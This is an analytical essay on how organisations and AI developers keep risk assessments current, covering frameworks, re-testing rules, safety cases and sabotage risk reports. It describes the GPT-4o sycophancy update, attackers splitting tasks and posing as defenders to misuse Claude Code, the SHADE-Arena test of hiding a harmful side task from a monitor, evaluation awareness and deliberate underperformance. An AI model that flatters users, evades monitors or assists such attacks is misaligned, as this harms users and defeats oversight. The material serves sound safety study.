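In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organisations to document their assumptions about an AI system's purpose, uses and risks, along with who will use it and where. It also asks them to monitor the system in use, plan periodic reviews, decide how often to hold them and make someone responsible. It doesn't require a trigger for reviewing each assumption. The pharmacy chain could follow the framework by listing its assumptions in a document and holding an annual review without consulting it.

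ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. A certified organisation must repeat its AI risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur, and keep records of the results. The organisation largely decides which changes are significant. The certificate is evidence that it has a process for keeping ratings current, but a particular rating can still be out of date.

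American bank regulators went into more detail much earlier. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It covers the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as deciding whom to lend to. The regulators told banks to document each model's key assumptions well enough for an outsider to understand them, to test how much the results depend on them, and to review every model at least once a year. A bank's inventory of models was to include the people responsible, the dates of past and planned checks, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. Unlike the review date in an ordinary register, which only sets when the manager should look again, an expected period of validity is a claim about how long the evidence will hold,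 so others can ask for the reasons behind it.

In the 2011 guidance, the regulators also advised banks to track how often staff override a model's result because they think it is wrong, since frequent overrides may mean that the model needs rebuilding. They warned that staff are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. They also pointed out that a cautious assumption may not stay cautious. This could happen to an AI developer that allows for a year of improvement in prompting if users make that much progress in four months.

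The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third regulator, replaced SR 11-7. Banks should still examine assumptions and monitor whether changes in products, clients or markets have affected a model. The regulators added a useful kind of trigger by asking banks that consider a model too minor for close oversight to watch for conditions that would make it important. But they dropped the annual minimum and the expected period of validity, and said they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also excluded generative AI and AI agents, saying these are new and changing rapidly, and left banks to choose suitable controls themselves.

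There is a reasonable case for the more flexible approach, because a large bank's models vary widely in importance and reviewing every one annually takes time from the few that could do serious damage. The drawback is that an outsider could easily check whether a bank had met an annual minimum, whereas it is much harder to show that a bank has reviewed a model less often than the model's risk justified.

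### Calendar reviews and event triggers

If an assumption is equally likely to fail on any day of the year, an organisation that reviews its ratings annually will rely on an expired rating for six months on average, and for up to a year. Quarterly reviews cut the average to about six weeks but take four times as many meetings. If an event triggers the review, the delay depends on how quickly someone notices the event. It can be less than a day, but if nobody notices, the review never happens.

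The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework for American agencies that are considering AI tools, uses both. Under its *Appendix H* (2026), agencies should arrange a yearly reassessment of systems that pose a "substantial risk", and the vendor should immediately do a full new assessment if any of five events occurs. The table lists these events, with an example of what each could miss.

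| Trigger | What counts | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System changes | An update alters core functions, learning or decision logic | An update that the vendor considers minor |
| Scope expansion | The agency applies the system to new uses or populations | Existing users who start using it differently |
| Performance issues | Unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or worsening results | Errors that nobody measures |
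| Rights concerns | Bias, unequal effects or constitutional problems | Harm to a group too small to stand out in the data |
| Environmental changes | Shifts in laws, policies or the human rights environment | More skilled attackers |

On this list, Instacart's problem in March 2020 would have counted only as a performance issue, and the trigger would have gone off after the predictions had become worse. A trigger on the assumption itself, such as sales of any common product doubling in a week, could have warned the company earlier. To write that trigger, someone would have had to notice beforehand that the model depended on stable shopping habits.

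The Council makes the vendor responsible for reassessment. The vendor knows the most about its own updates but has a commercial reason to find that nothing important has changed. It may also know little about how an agency uses the product. If a police force starts using a tool for a new purpose, for example, the vendor can't respond until the force tells it. For systems already in use, the Council's *Appendix I* (2026) describes a retroactive assessment that records when the agency first deployed the system, whether an original assessment exists and how the new one differs from it. That record helps later readers work out whether an assumption expired or was false from the start.

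Brecker and colleagues argue that assessors should set a separate period of validity for each AI system, rather than a standard one such as three years, and should monitor the system's surroundings as well as its code. They based this on interviews with 26 engineers, auditors and researchers between August and November 2022. Several interviewees had seen systems become less accurate because the weather or lighting changed or machinery aged, even though the software stayed the same. The interviews ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they mostly reflect experience with earlier kinds of AI. They also record practitioners' beliefs about expired assessments and do not measure how common such assessments are.

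Interviewees said that monitoring tools were expensive enough to make some uses of AI unprofitable, and that assessors often had to re-examine the whole system after a change to one part. Both problems make sensitive triggers less attractive. Requiring a full reassessment after every update could therefore lead a company to delay useful fixes or describe large updates as small ones. It makes more sense to match the response to the event, for example by repeating one test after a minor update and reopening the whole rating after a major one. The calendar review is still necessary for events that nobody foresaw, and for checking that the triggers still work.

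### Models that a supplier can change

A system change can trigger a review of the risk assessment only if the organisation learns of the change. An organisation that rents a language model usually reaches it over the internet and can't inspect it. The supplier may replace the model, retrain it, or alter the instructions and filters around it without changing the product's name.

The bank regulators dealt with an early form of this problem in 2011. They told banks to get evidence from vendors about how a model works, what assumptions it relies on and where it might fail, and to expect vendors to monitor its performance and share the results. Banks also had to check the model against their own outcomes and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to negotiate monitoring and reassessment into their contracts, or at least to discuss triggers for reassessment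 and access to data with the vendor. A large bank or a national police force may get such terms, but a pharmacy chain probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract. Some governments place legal duties on model developers, but these don't necessarily entitle the chain to notice of every update.

Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which postpones the change. The chain can also test the model itself by sending it the same 1,000 medicine questions every week. If pharmacists judged 10 of the original answers dangerous, chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about three, so 25 dangerous answers in a later week would be strong evidence that something had changed. This check doesn't depend on the supplier announcing a change, but it can reveal only changes that the questions cover.

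### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

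OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published on 2 May, describes how the company decided to release the update. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which kinds of answer a model learns to give. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The pharmacy's three figures likewise seemed acceptable separately but were not acceptable in combination.

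Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The tests that could block a release for safety reasons mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the measurements. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

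The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The company had used such feedback to train the model and then relied on users' reactions to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' doubts were vague, but they were one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on whether ordinary users enjoyed the conversation.

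OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. This had not been a main focus of its safety work. Sycophancy is mostly a nuisance when a user asks about a business email, but it is much more dangerous when the user is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. The assumption that few people asked ChatGPT for such advice seems to have gone out of date gradually, and OpenAI gave no figures that would date the change. By contrast, the assumption that its release tests would catch a serious change in behaviour was false from the start, because they did not measure sycophancy.

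OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not actively announced this update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A customer that relied on OpenAI's announcements to decide when to review its own risk assessment would therefore have had little reason to do so before the complaints began.

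### Systems that keep learning

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A customer who knew when each was released could have repeated its tests afterward, but a system that learns continually from its users has no release dates to schedule tests around.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes continual learning from the usual way of deploying a language model. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and then release it. Users' conversations don't alter the weights until the developer trains a new version. In continual learning, the weights keep changing while people use the model, so the model in use after six months is no longer the one that assessors tested. The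 Initiative separates this from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which doesn't change the weights. The distinction is less clear-cut for a risk assessment, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and a reassessment trigger that covered only changes to the weights would miss that effect.

In the Initiative's main example, an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot passes its safety tests by refusing to write malicious software. Once in use, it learns from which answers satisfy users. Many users who object to its refusals are security professionals with a good reason for asking, so CodeBot gradually learns to refuse less often. The original test result is therefore no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot or decided to update it.

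One of the Initiative's proposals is a "drift bound", a limit on how far a system may move from its tested state before a new assessment starts automatically. Comparing the system with its original test results can catch gradual changes that a day-to-day comparison misses. Suppose CodeBot refuses 98% of malicious requests when assessors test it, and the figure then falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. A trigger that goes off when the rate falls by more than one point in a day will never go off, even though CodeBot refuses only 80% after 180 days. If the trigger compares each day with the original test instead, it goes off on the eleventh day.

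A developer who tests frequently would need several thousand test requests each time to tell a one-point fall from chance. The Initiative warns that a system that learns from everything it encounters may learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Developers could reduce this problem by testing a frozen copy of the system. The Initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, but it describes none of its proposals as fully developed.

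In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that some organisations had avoided it in simpler systems too, because they lacked the time and money to reassess a whole system after every round of learning. Organisations that do adopt it will also have to decide which changes to measure. For example, CodeBot could learn far more about how to break into computers from security researchers' ordinary questions while still refusing 98% of malicious requests.

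## Capability thresholds, re-testing intervals and safety-case templates, 2023 to 2025

The developers of the most capable models change those models themselves, so they don't have to wait for a supplier to notify them. From 2023, several published policies stating how much a model could improve before they would retest it for dangerous abilities, and what they would do if they found any.

### If-then policies

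Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September. Under the policy, if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability named in advance, Anthropic must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered levels, an idea borrowed from biology laboratories, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. If a model reached either threshold before the level 3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

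A threshold of this kind is a trigger attached to the assumption that a model cannot do something. A developer finds out what a model can do only by testing it, so the policy also needs a rule for when to test. Most early rules used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling both increases effective compute fourfold.

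OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies later revised their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set a new re-testing interval, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no commitment to a regular interval in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

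| Policy | When the developer tests again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | As an aim, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
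| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No fixed interval |

The 2023 policy also set out what Anthropic would do after a bad test result. If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would pause and work out whether the model was close to the threshold or the test was too sensitive. If the model had already passed the threshold, senior staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Under a separate rule, if a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Few of the registers in the previous section would have had such a plan for an assumption that was false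 from the start.

### How much margin a re-testing rule needs

Between two tests, a developer relies on the last result. The test therefore has to give a warning while the model is still some way below the dangerous level, and that distance is the safety margin. Suppose that ability, on whatever scale the developer uses, doubles every *d* months and that tests are *t* months apart. A model that only just avoids a warning in one test can improve before the next by a factor of

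2^(*t*/*d*).

If ability doubles every four months and the tests are six months apart (both invented figures), ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The warning threshold should therefore be about 35% of the dangerous level. With tests every three months, the growth factor would be only about 1.7. Doubling the interval squares the factor, so a developer that tests half as often needs a much wider margin.

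The model may continue to improve during testing. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. Adding that month to the example gives 2^(7/4), or about 3.4.

A rule based on effective compute directly limits how much a model can grow between tests, as long as somebody measures the compute promptly. In 2023 Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold margin below the capability threshold, so that training could continue during testing. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

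In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its re-testing interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this explanation and calls the new rule weaker than the old one.

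Either side could be right, depending on how much the extra time improved the testing. Suppose hurried testers draw out half of a model's ability and thorough testers draw out all of it. Hurried tests every three months then need a margin of about 3.4 (1.7 × 2), while thorough tests every six months need only 2.8. The longer interval is safer in this example, but it would not be if the extra time improved the results by a factor of less than 1.7. Anthropic could not settle the matter by measurement. In 2025 it still had no metric for the effect of these improvements, so it counted them in calendar time.

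### Improvements without new training

The margin also has to cover better prompts, new tools and extra computation per answer, and these gains multiply. After a fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's 2023 margin had a factor of 1.5 left. If better prompts and a new tool each had the same effect as a 30% increase in effective compute, their combined effect would be a factor of 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7, and the model would pass the threshold before its next test.

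More computation per answer can have a large effect if the user can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a practice computer in 5% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20,

or about 64%, whereas a tester who allowed one attempt would report 5%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

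A price cut can have the same effect. An attacker who can afford five attempts has a 23% chance of success. If the price falls by three quarters, the same budget pays for 20 attempts and the chance rises to 64%, even though neither the model nor the attacker is more skilled. Few developers commit to monitoring such changes. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies and gave ten of them scores of 10% or less for monitoring risk factors outside the model, such as attackers' skill or the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities.

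By 2025 Anthropic's policy described its margin in words. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic thereby acknowledged that later advances could make an assessment out of date, but people can disagree afterwards about whether an advance was surprising. A more useful requirement was that staff informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. If the results improve by more than the forecast, the developer knows that its margin rested on a bad estimate.

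### A safety case based on inability

Besides thresholds and margins, a developer needs an argument for why a good test result means that a model is safe. For the models of 2024, this was usually what Buhl and colleagues call an "inability argument", the claim that the system cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, works out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks.

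The template's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports it by identifying the harmful attacks that need the least sophisticated abilities and describing each one's threat actor, method and target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the next level of threat actor, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

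Nobody can test a model's usefulness to attackers on a real power station, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict success in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer first measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. It then tests non-experts with the model's help, or the model working alone as an agent. If these results stay below the apprentices' level, the developer can argue that the model would not give a non-expert meaningful help.

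Attacks unlike any seen before need different treatment, because nobody knows what to test. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the argument. Harm might occur faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

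The argument about known attacks depends on at least five assumptions. Goemans and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each of them.

| Subject | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere | AI might increase the number and scale of attacks as well as attackers' skill |
| Threat actors | People in the experiments resemble real attackers | Volunteers have different motives and constraints |
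| Proxy tasks | Poor results on the exercises mean little help in a real attack | Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and skills may combine in ways that separate tasks miss |
| Elicitation | Testers draw out as much ability as attackers would | Attackers may keep their methods secret, and governments may have better data for fine-tuning |
| Elicitation | The model isn't underperforming on purpose | Fine-tuning, the main check, might fail to bring out a hidden ability |

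The template treats each claim as true or false. The paper that presents it suggests that developers could assign probabilities instead, which would show how quickly doubt accumulates. If the five assumptions were independent and each were 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five held would be 0.9^5, or about 59%.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each attack. The attackers had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing login details that didn't work.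 Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could check little of this account.

The campaign is a useful check on the template's assumptions because it happened less than a year after Goemans and colleagues wrote them down. It could not refute the template, because the template was an illustration and not a safety case for Claude.

The assumption about the easiest attacks proved the weakest. The attackers were already professionals, and Claude mainly gave them speed and volume. A model that is useless to beginners could still let a small expert team attack far more organisations than before, and a developer that tested only for help to beginners would miss this. Goemans and colleagues had identified this gap as a question for further research. They had also called it speculative that AI systems would act autonomously rather than just assist a human attacker. The assumption was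 arguably incomplete from the start, but the safety case came to depend on it only when models could carry out long stretches of an attack by themselves.

The evidence on proxy tasks is weaker, because Anthropic didn't compare the campaign with Claude's results on capture-the-flag challenges. Still, separate exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness might well not have predicted the campaign, because much of Claude's value to the attackers came from linking many steps across many targets. Developers could fix this without abandoning the template. Goemans and colleagues note that testers can usually turn even complex, multi-step exercises into capture-the-flag challenges.

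The campaign cast less doubt on the assumption that testers can match attackers' elicitation. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied mostly on widely available security tools, so testers could have given the model similar ones. They would also have needed to test it as an agent, which the template recommends because a skilled attacker can do more by building an agent than by typing questions. The campaign gave no evidence on whether volunteers resemble real attackers or whether models underperform on purpose.

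Anthropic noticed the campaign by monitoring how people used its models, but only after the attackers had entered some networks. Most of the techniques were familiar, so under the template they would have counted as known attacks, for which the safety case relies on tests before release. It would be more prudent to monitor for known attacks as well.

In May 2025, Anthropic's own if-then policy also set no level of cyber ability that would require stronger safeguards. It had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but it put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities for "ongoing assessment". Anthropic planned to consult experts, test the models and consider restricting access.

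### Acting as though a model had crossed a threshold

Anthropic did have a threshold for weapons, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its tests could not show whether the model had crossed this threshold. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for earlier models but no longer could, so it applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time.

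This followed from the policy's rule that Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if staff could not show that the model was far enough below it. The company expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

The burden of proof can greatly change when a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the threshold is a score of 100 and a model's true score could be anywhere from half to twice its measured score. A developer that waits for proof that the model is over the threshold will not act until the measured score reaches 200, while one that must prove the model is under the threshold has to act at 50. Models with measured scores between 50 and 200 would get the stronger safeguards only under the second rule.

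The second rule has drawbacks. Stricter filters can block legitimate questions from biologists, for example, and a company that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to find out whether it needed them. But when the risk is a biological weapon, omitting necessary safeguards is much worse than applying unnecessary ones. The rule also means that disagreement about test results needn't delay protection.

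After the decision, the risk rating depended mainly on whether the safeguards worked and covered the model's use. The policy set seven requirements for safeguards against misuse. One was to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk remained within the accepted range, which is close to Koopman's idea of a safety performance indicator. Another was to document how models on partners' platforms would meet the same standard. Anthropic also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

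Anthropic still needed inability arguments to show that the model was well below the next threshold, which was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The version of the policy that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to protect against. It defined them as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights, or who can request temporary access.

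### Do the frameworks state their assumptions?

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the practice. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency. The team first published the study in December 2025, and the scores here come from a version revised in 2026.

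One criterion is whether the framework states the assumptions that its "assurance processes" need in order to work. Stelling and colleagues use this term for measures against losing control of an AI system. One such assumption is that a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reaches its answers. To score well, a company also has to justify its assumptions by testing them.

| Developer | Overall score | Frequency of re-testing | Stated assumptions |
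|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scored highest on assumptions because it acknowledged that its assurance processes depend on some, such as how a model is inclined to behave, though it did not list the assumptions behind particular processes. Anthropic had the most complete rule for when to re-test but stated almost none of its assumptions, so a developer can have a good re-testing schedule without a good record of what its tests assume.

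The criterion does not cover assumptions about misuse, such as who might attack or whether a filter runs on all traffic. It also has little effect on the overall score. Multiplying the published weights (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25) shows that a framework with a perfect account of its assumptions would score only 0.75 percentage points higher than one with none. The overall score is therefore of little use for judging whether a company records its assumptions.

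The researchers caution that they scored companies' written commitments rather than their actions, and checked only whether each commitment was present, without judging its quality. They excluded documents about individual models, where a developer might explain its assumptions more fully. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, has a chapter on risk reports.

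Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of some frameworks, and a few of the changes made it harder to tell when an assumption had failed. In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases after adversarial testing and revisions to its threat models. In the September 2025 version, the company wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. It also changed its threshold for accelerating AI research. The earlier threshold gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one uses a comparison to "historical rates". An outsider could try to check the earlier threshold against data, but the new one has no agreed baseline.

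Some developers made their precautions depend more on what their rivals did. In 2023 Anthropic refused to treat other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because this could start a "race to the bottom". By 2025 its policy allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk. Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One argument for such clauses is that a cautious company that loses its customers to a reckless one may not make anyone safer. But a developer that relies on such a clause depends on its competitors' safeguards, which it can't inspect.

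### Safety cases that begin at deployment

Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) that it was drawing on risk management in other high-consequence industries. Feakins and colleagues argued in 2026 that safety cases for frontier AI have taken their name from those industries but left out much of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their record elsewhere, but that record is not a reason to trust AI safety cases if developers omit the practices behind it.

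Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. Developers test the model, find no dangerous ability and argue that it is safe. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. Engineers do test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but the tests are one step in a longer argument.

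A safety case that starts at release can also omit assumptions from earlier stages. Suppose a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, and the model then does badly on a biology test. A year later, another team trains the next model on new data without that filter. If the safety case contains only the test result, readers won't learn that the result depended on the filter. If it begins with the choice of data, the second team can see that it has removed a control.

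Feakins and colleagues also criticise one step in the cyber template. It supports the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks directly with evidence of monitoring, a revision protocol and an emergency procedure, without explaining why these measures would be enough. They also find the literature unclear about what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a badly specified goal that a developer knows it has given a system becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

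They recommend that developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the steps taken to reduce it. Developers should first try to remove each hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

The criticism is fair about emphasis but somewhat harsh, because the template does include monitoring and revision after release. Goemans and colleagues chose to address release decisions and expected more capable systems to need safety cases for training as well. AI developers also have a better reason than aircraft engineers to rely on tests of the finished product. An engineer can calculate much of an engine's strength from its design, but nobody can yet predict from a model's training data and settings exactly what it will be able to do. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to be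 difficult to apply to frontier AI. Their own example, a diagram covering weapons and deceptive models, uses evidence from published research rather than one developer's records, so it doesn't show that their approach would work better in practice.

In the espionage campaign, skilled attackers found a new use for a finished product, so better records of development would not have helped much. To notice this new use in time, a developer would have needed someone to compare the safety case's description of likely attackers with the people actually using the model.

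## Risk reports that list what would invalidate them, October 2025 to February 2026

Even a company that records its assumptions carefully can fail to notice when one stops being true, unless it also writes down what that would look like. Anthropic began publishing such descriptions in October 2025, in a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model helping with safety research might falsify the results. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk focused on Claude Opus 4 and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's policy required such a report only for models that came closer to automating AI research, so this one was practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage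 Risk Report* that they called it a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, and that "safety case" might have implied they had reduced the risk to a level set in advance.

The rating depended heavily on three claims about Opus 4. The first was that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and called software functions that didn't exist, so it would probably have made noticeable mistakes in carrying out a long secret plan.

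The second claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, even when told to. Part of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task while a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. The first model succeeds if it completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stays below 30 out of 100. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could write down its reasoning where the monitor could not see it, which made the test artificially easy. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite clear instructions not to.

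The third claim was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might misbehave in rare, isolated situations. The main evidence for this claim was an alignment audit, a set of tests and investigations used to look for such goals.

These claims support one another. An audit is more convincing if the model is bad at hiding things, and simple monitoring is more likely to work if the model often makes mistakes. So a new model that was much better at deception would weaken both the second and third claims. Anthropic acknowledged this by calling its findings on capability, its findings on alignment and its safeguards all "load-bearing".

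### Which later models the pilot covered

Anthropic expected to release more models soon, so it listed 13 claims that a later model or discovery might invalidate, each with at least one example of what would undermine it. If all 13 still held, the rating would also cover the later model.

By the time Anthropic finished the report, it had three newer models to apply this to. It checked all 13 claims for Claude Opus 4.1 and decided that the rating applied to it. A lightweight audit had found no major new concerns, and the model was no better than Opus 4 at SHADE-Arena. For six of the claims, Anthropic wrote only that the release changed nothing.

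The rating didn't cover the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said this was because Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities and both models had greater evaluation awareness. It didn't link these reasons to particular claims on its list. Sonnet 4.5's capabilities probably relate to the claim that a new model has no abilities that would call the audit into question. Evaluation awareness probably relates to the claim that the audit's methods are good enough to find dangerous goals, since a model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts.

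The report was therefore out of date for two of Anthropic's newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the day it came out. Anthropic said that covering them would take "at least minor revisions". That disclosure was useful, because a reader who saw only "very low" could easily have assumed that the rating applied to everything the company sold, but the report still gave no sabotage rating for either model. The need for revisions meant that the existing argument didn't settle how risky the two models were, not that either was more dangerous.

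### What METR accepted and doubted

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and further internal material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that the rating also covered Opus 4.1. It accepted the first of the three claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

METR's main doubt was about the word "complex". Even if Opus 4 could not hide a complicated plan, recognising a test or concealing a bad motive could be simple enough to do without written reasoning. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A monitor reading the model's reasoning would find nothing suspicious, and the audit might be less reliable than Anthropic thought. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, because of the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models. The first reason weakens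 as models become more capable.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its own judgement to depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since that might teach the model to keep them out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the company revised parts of the report.

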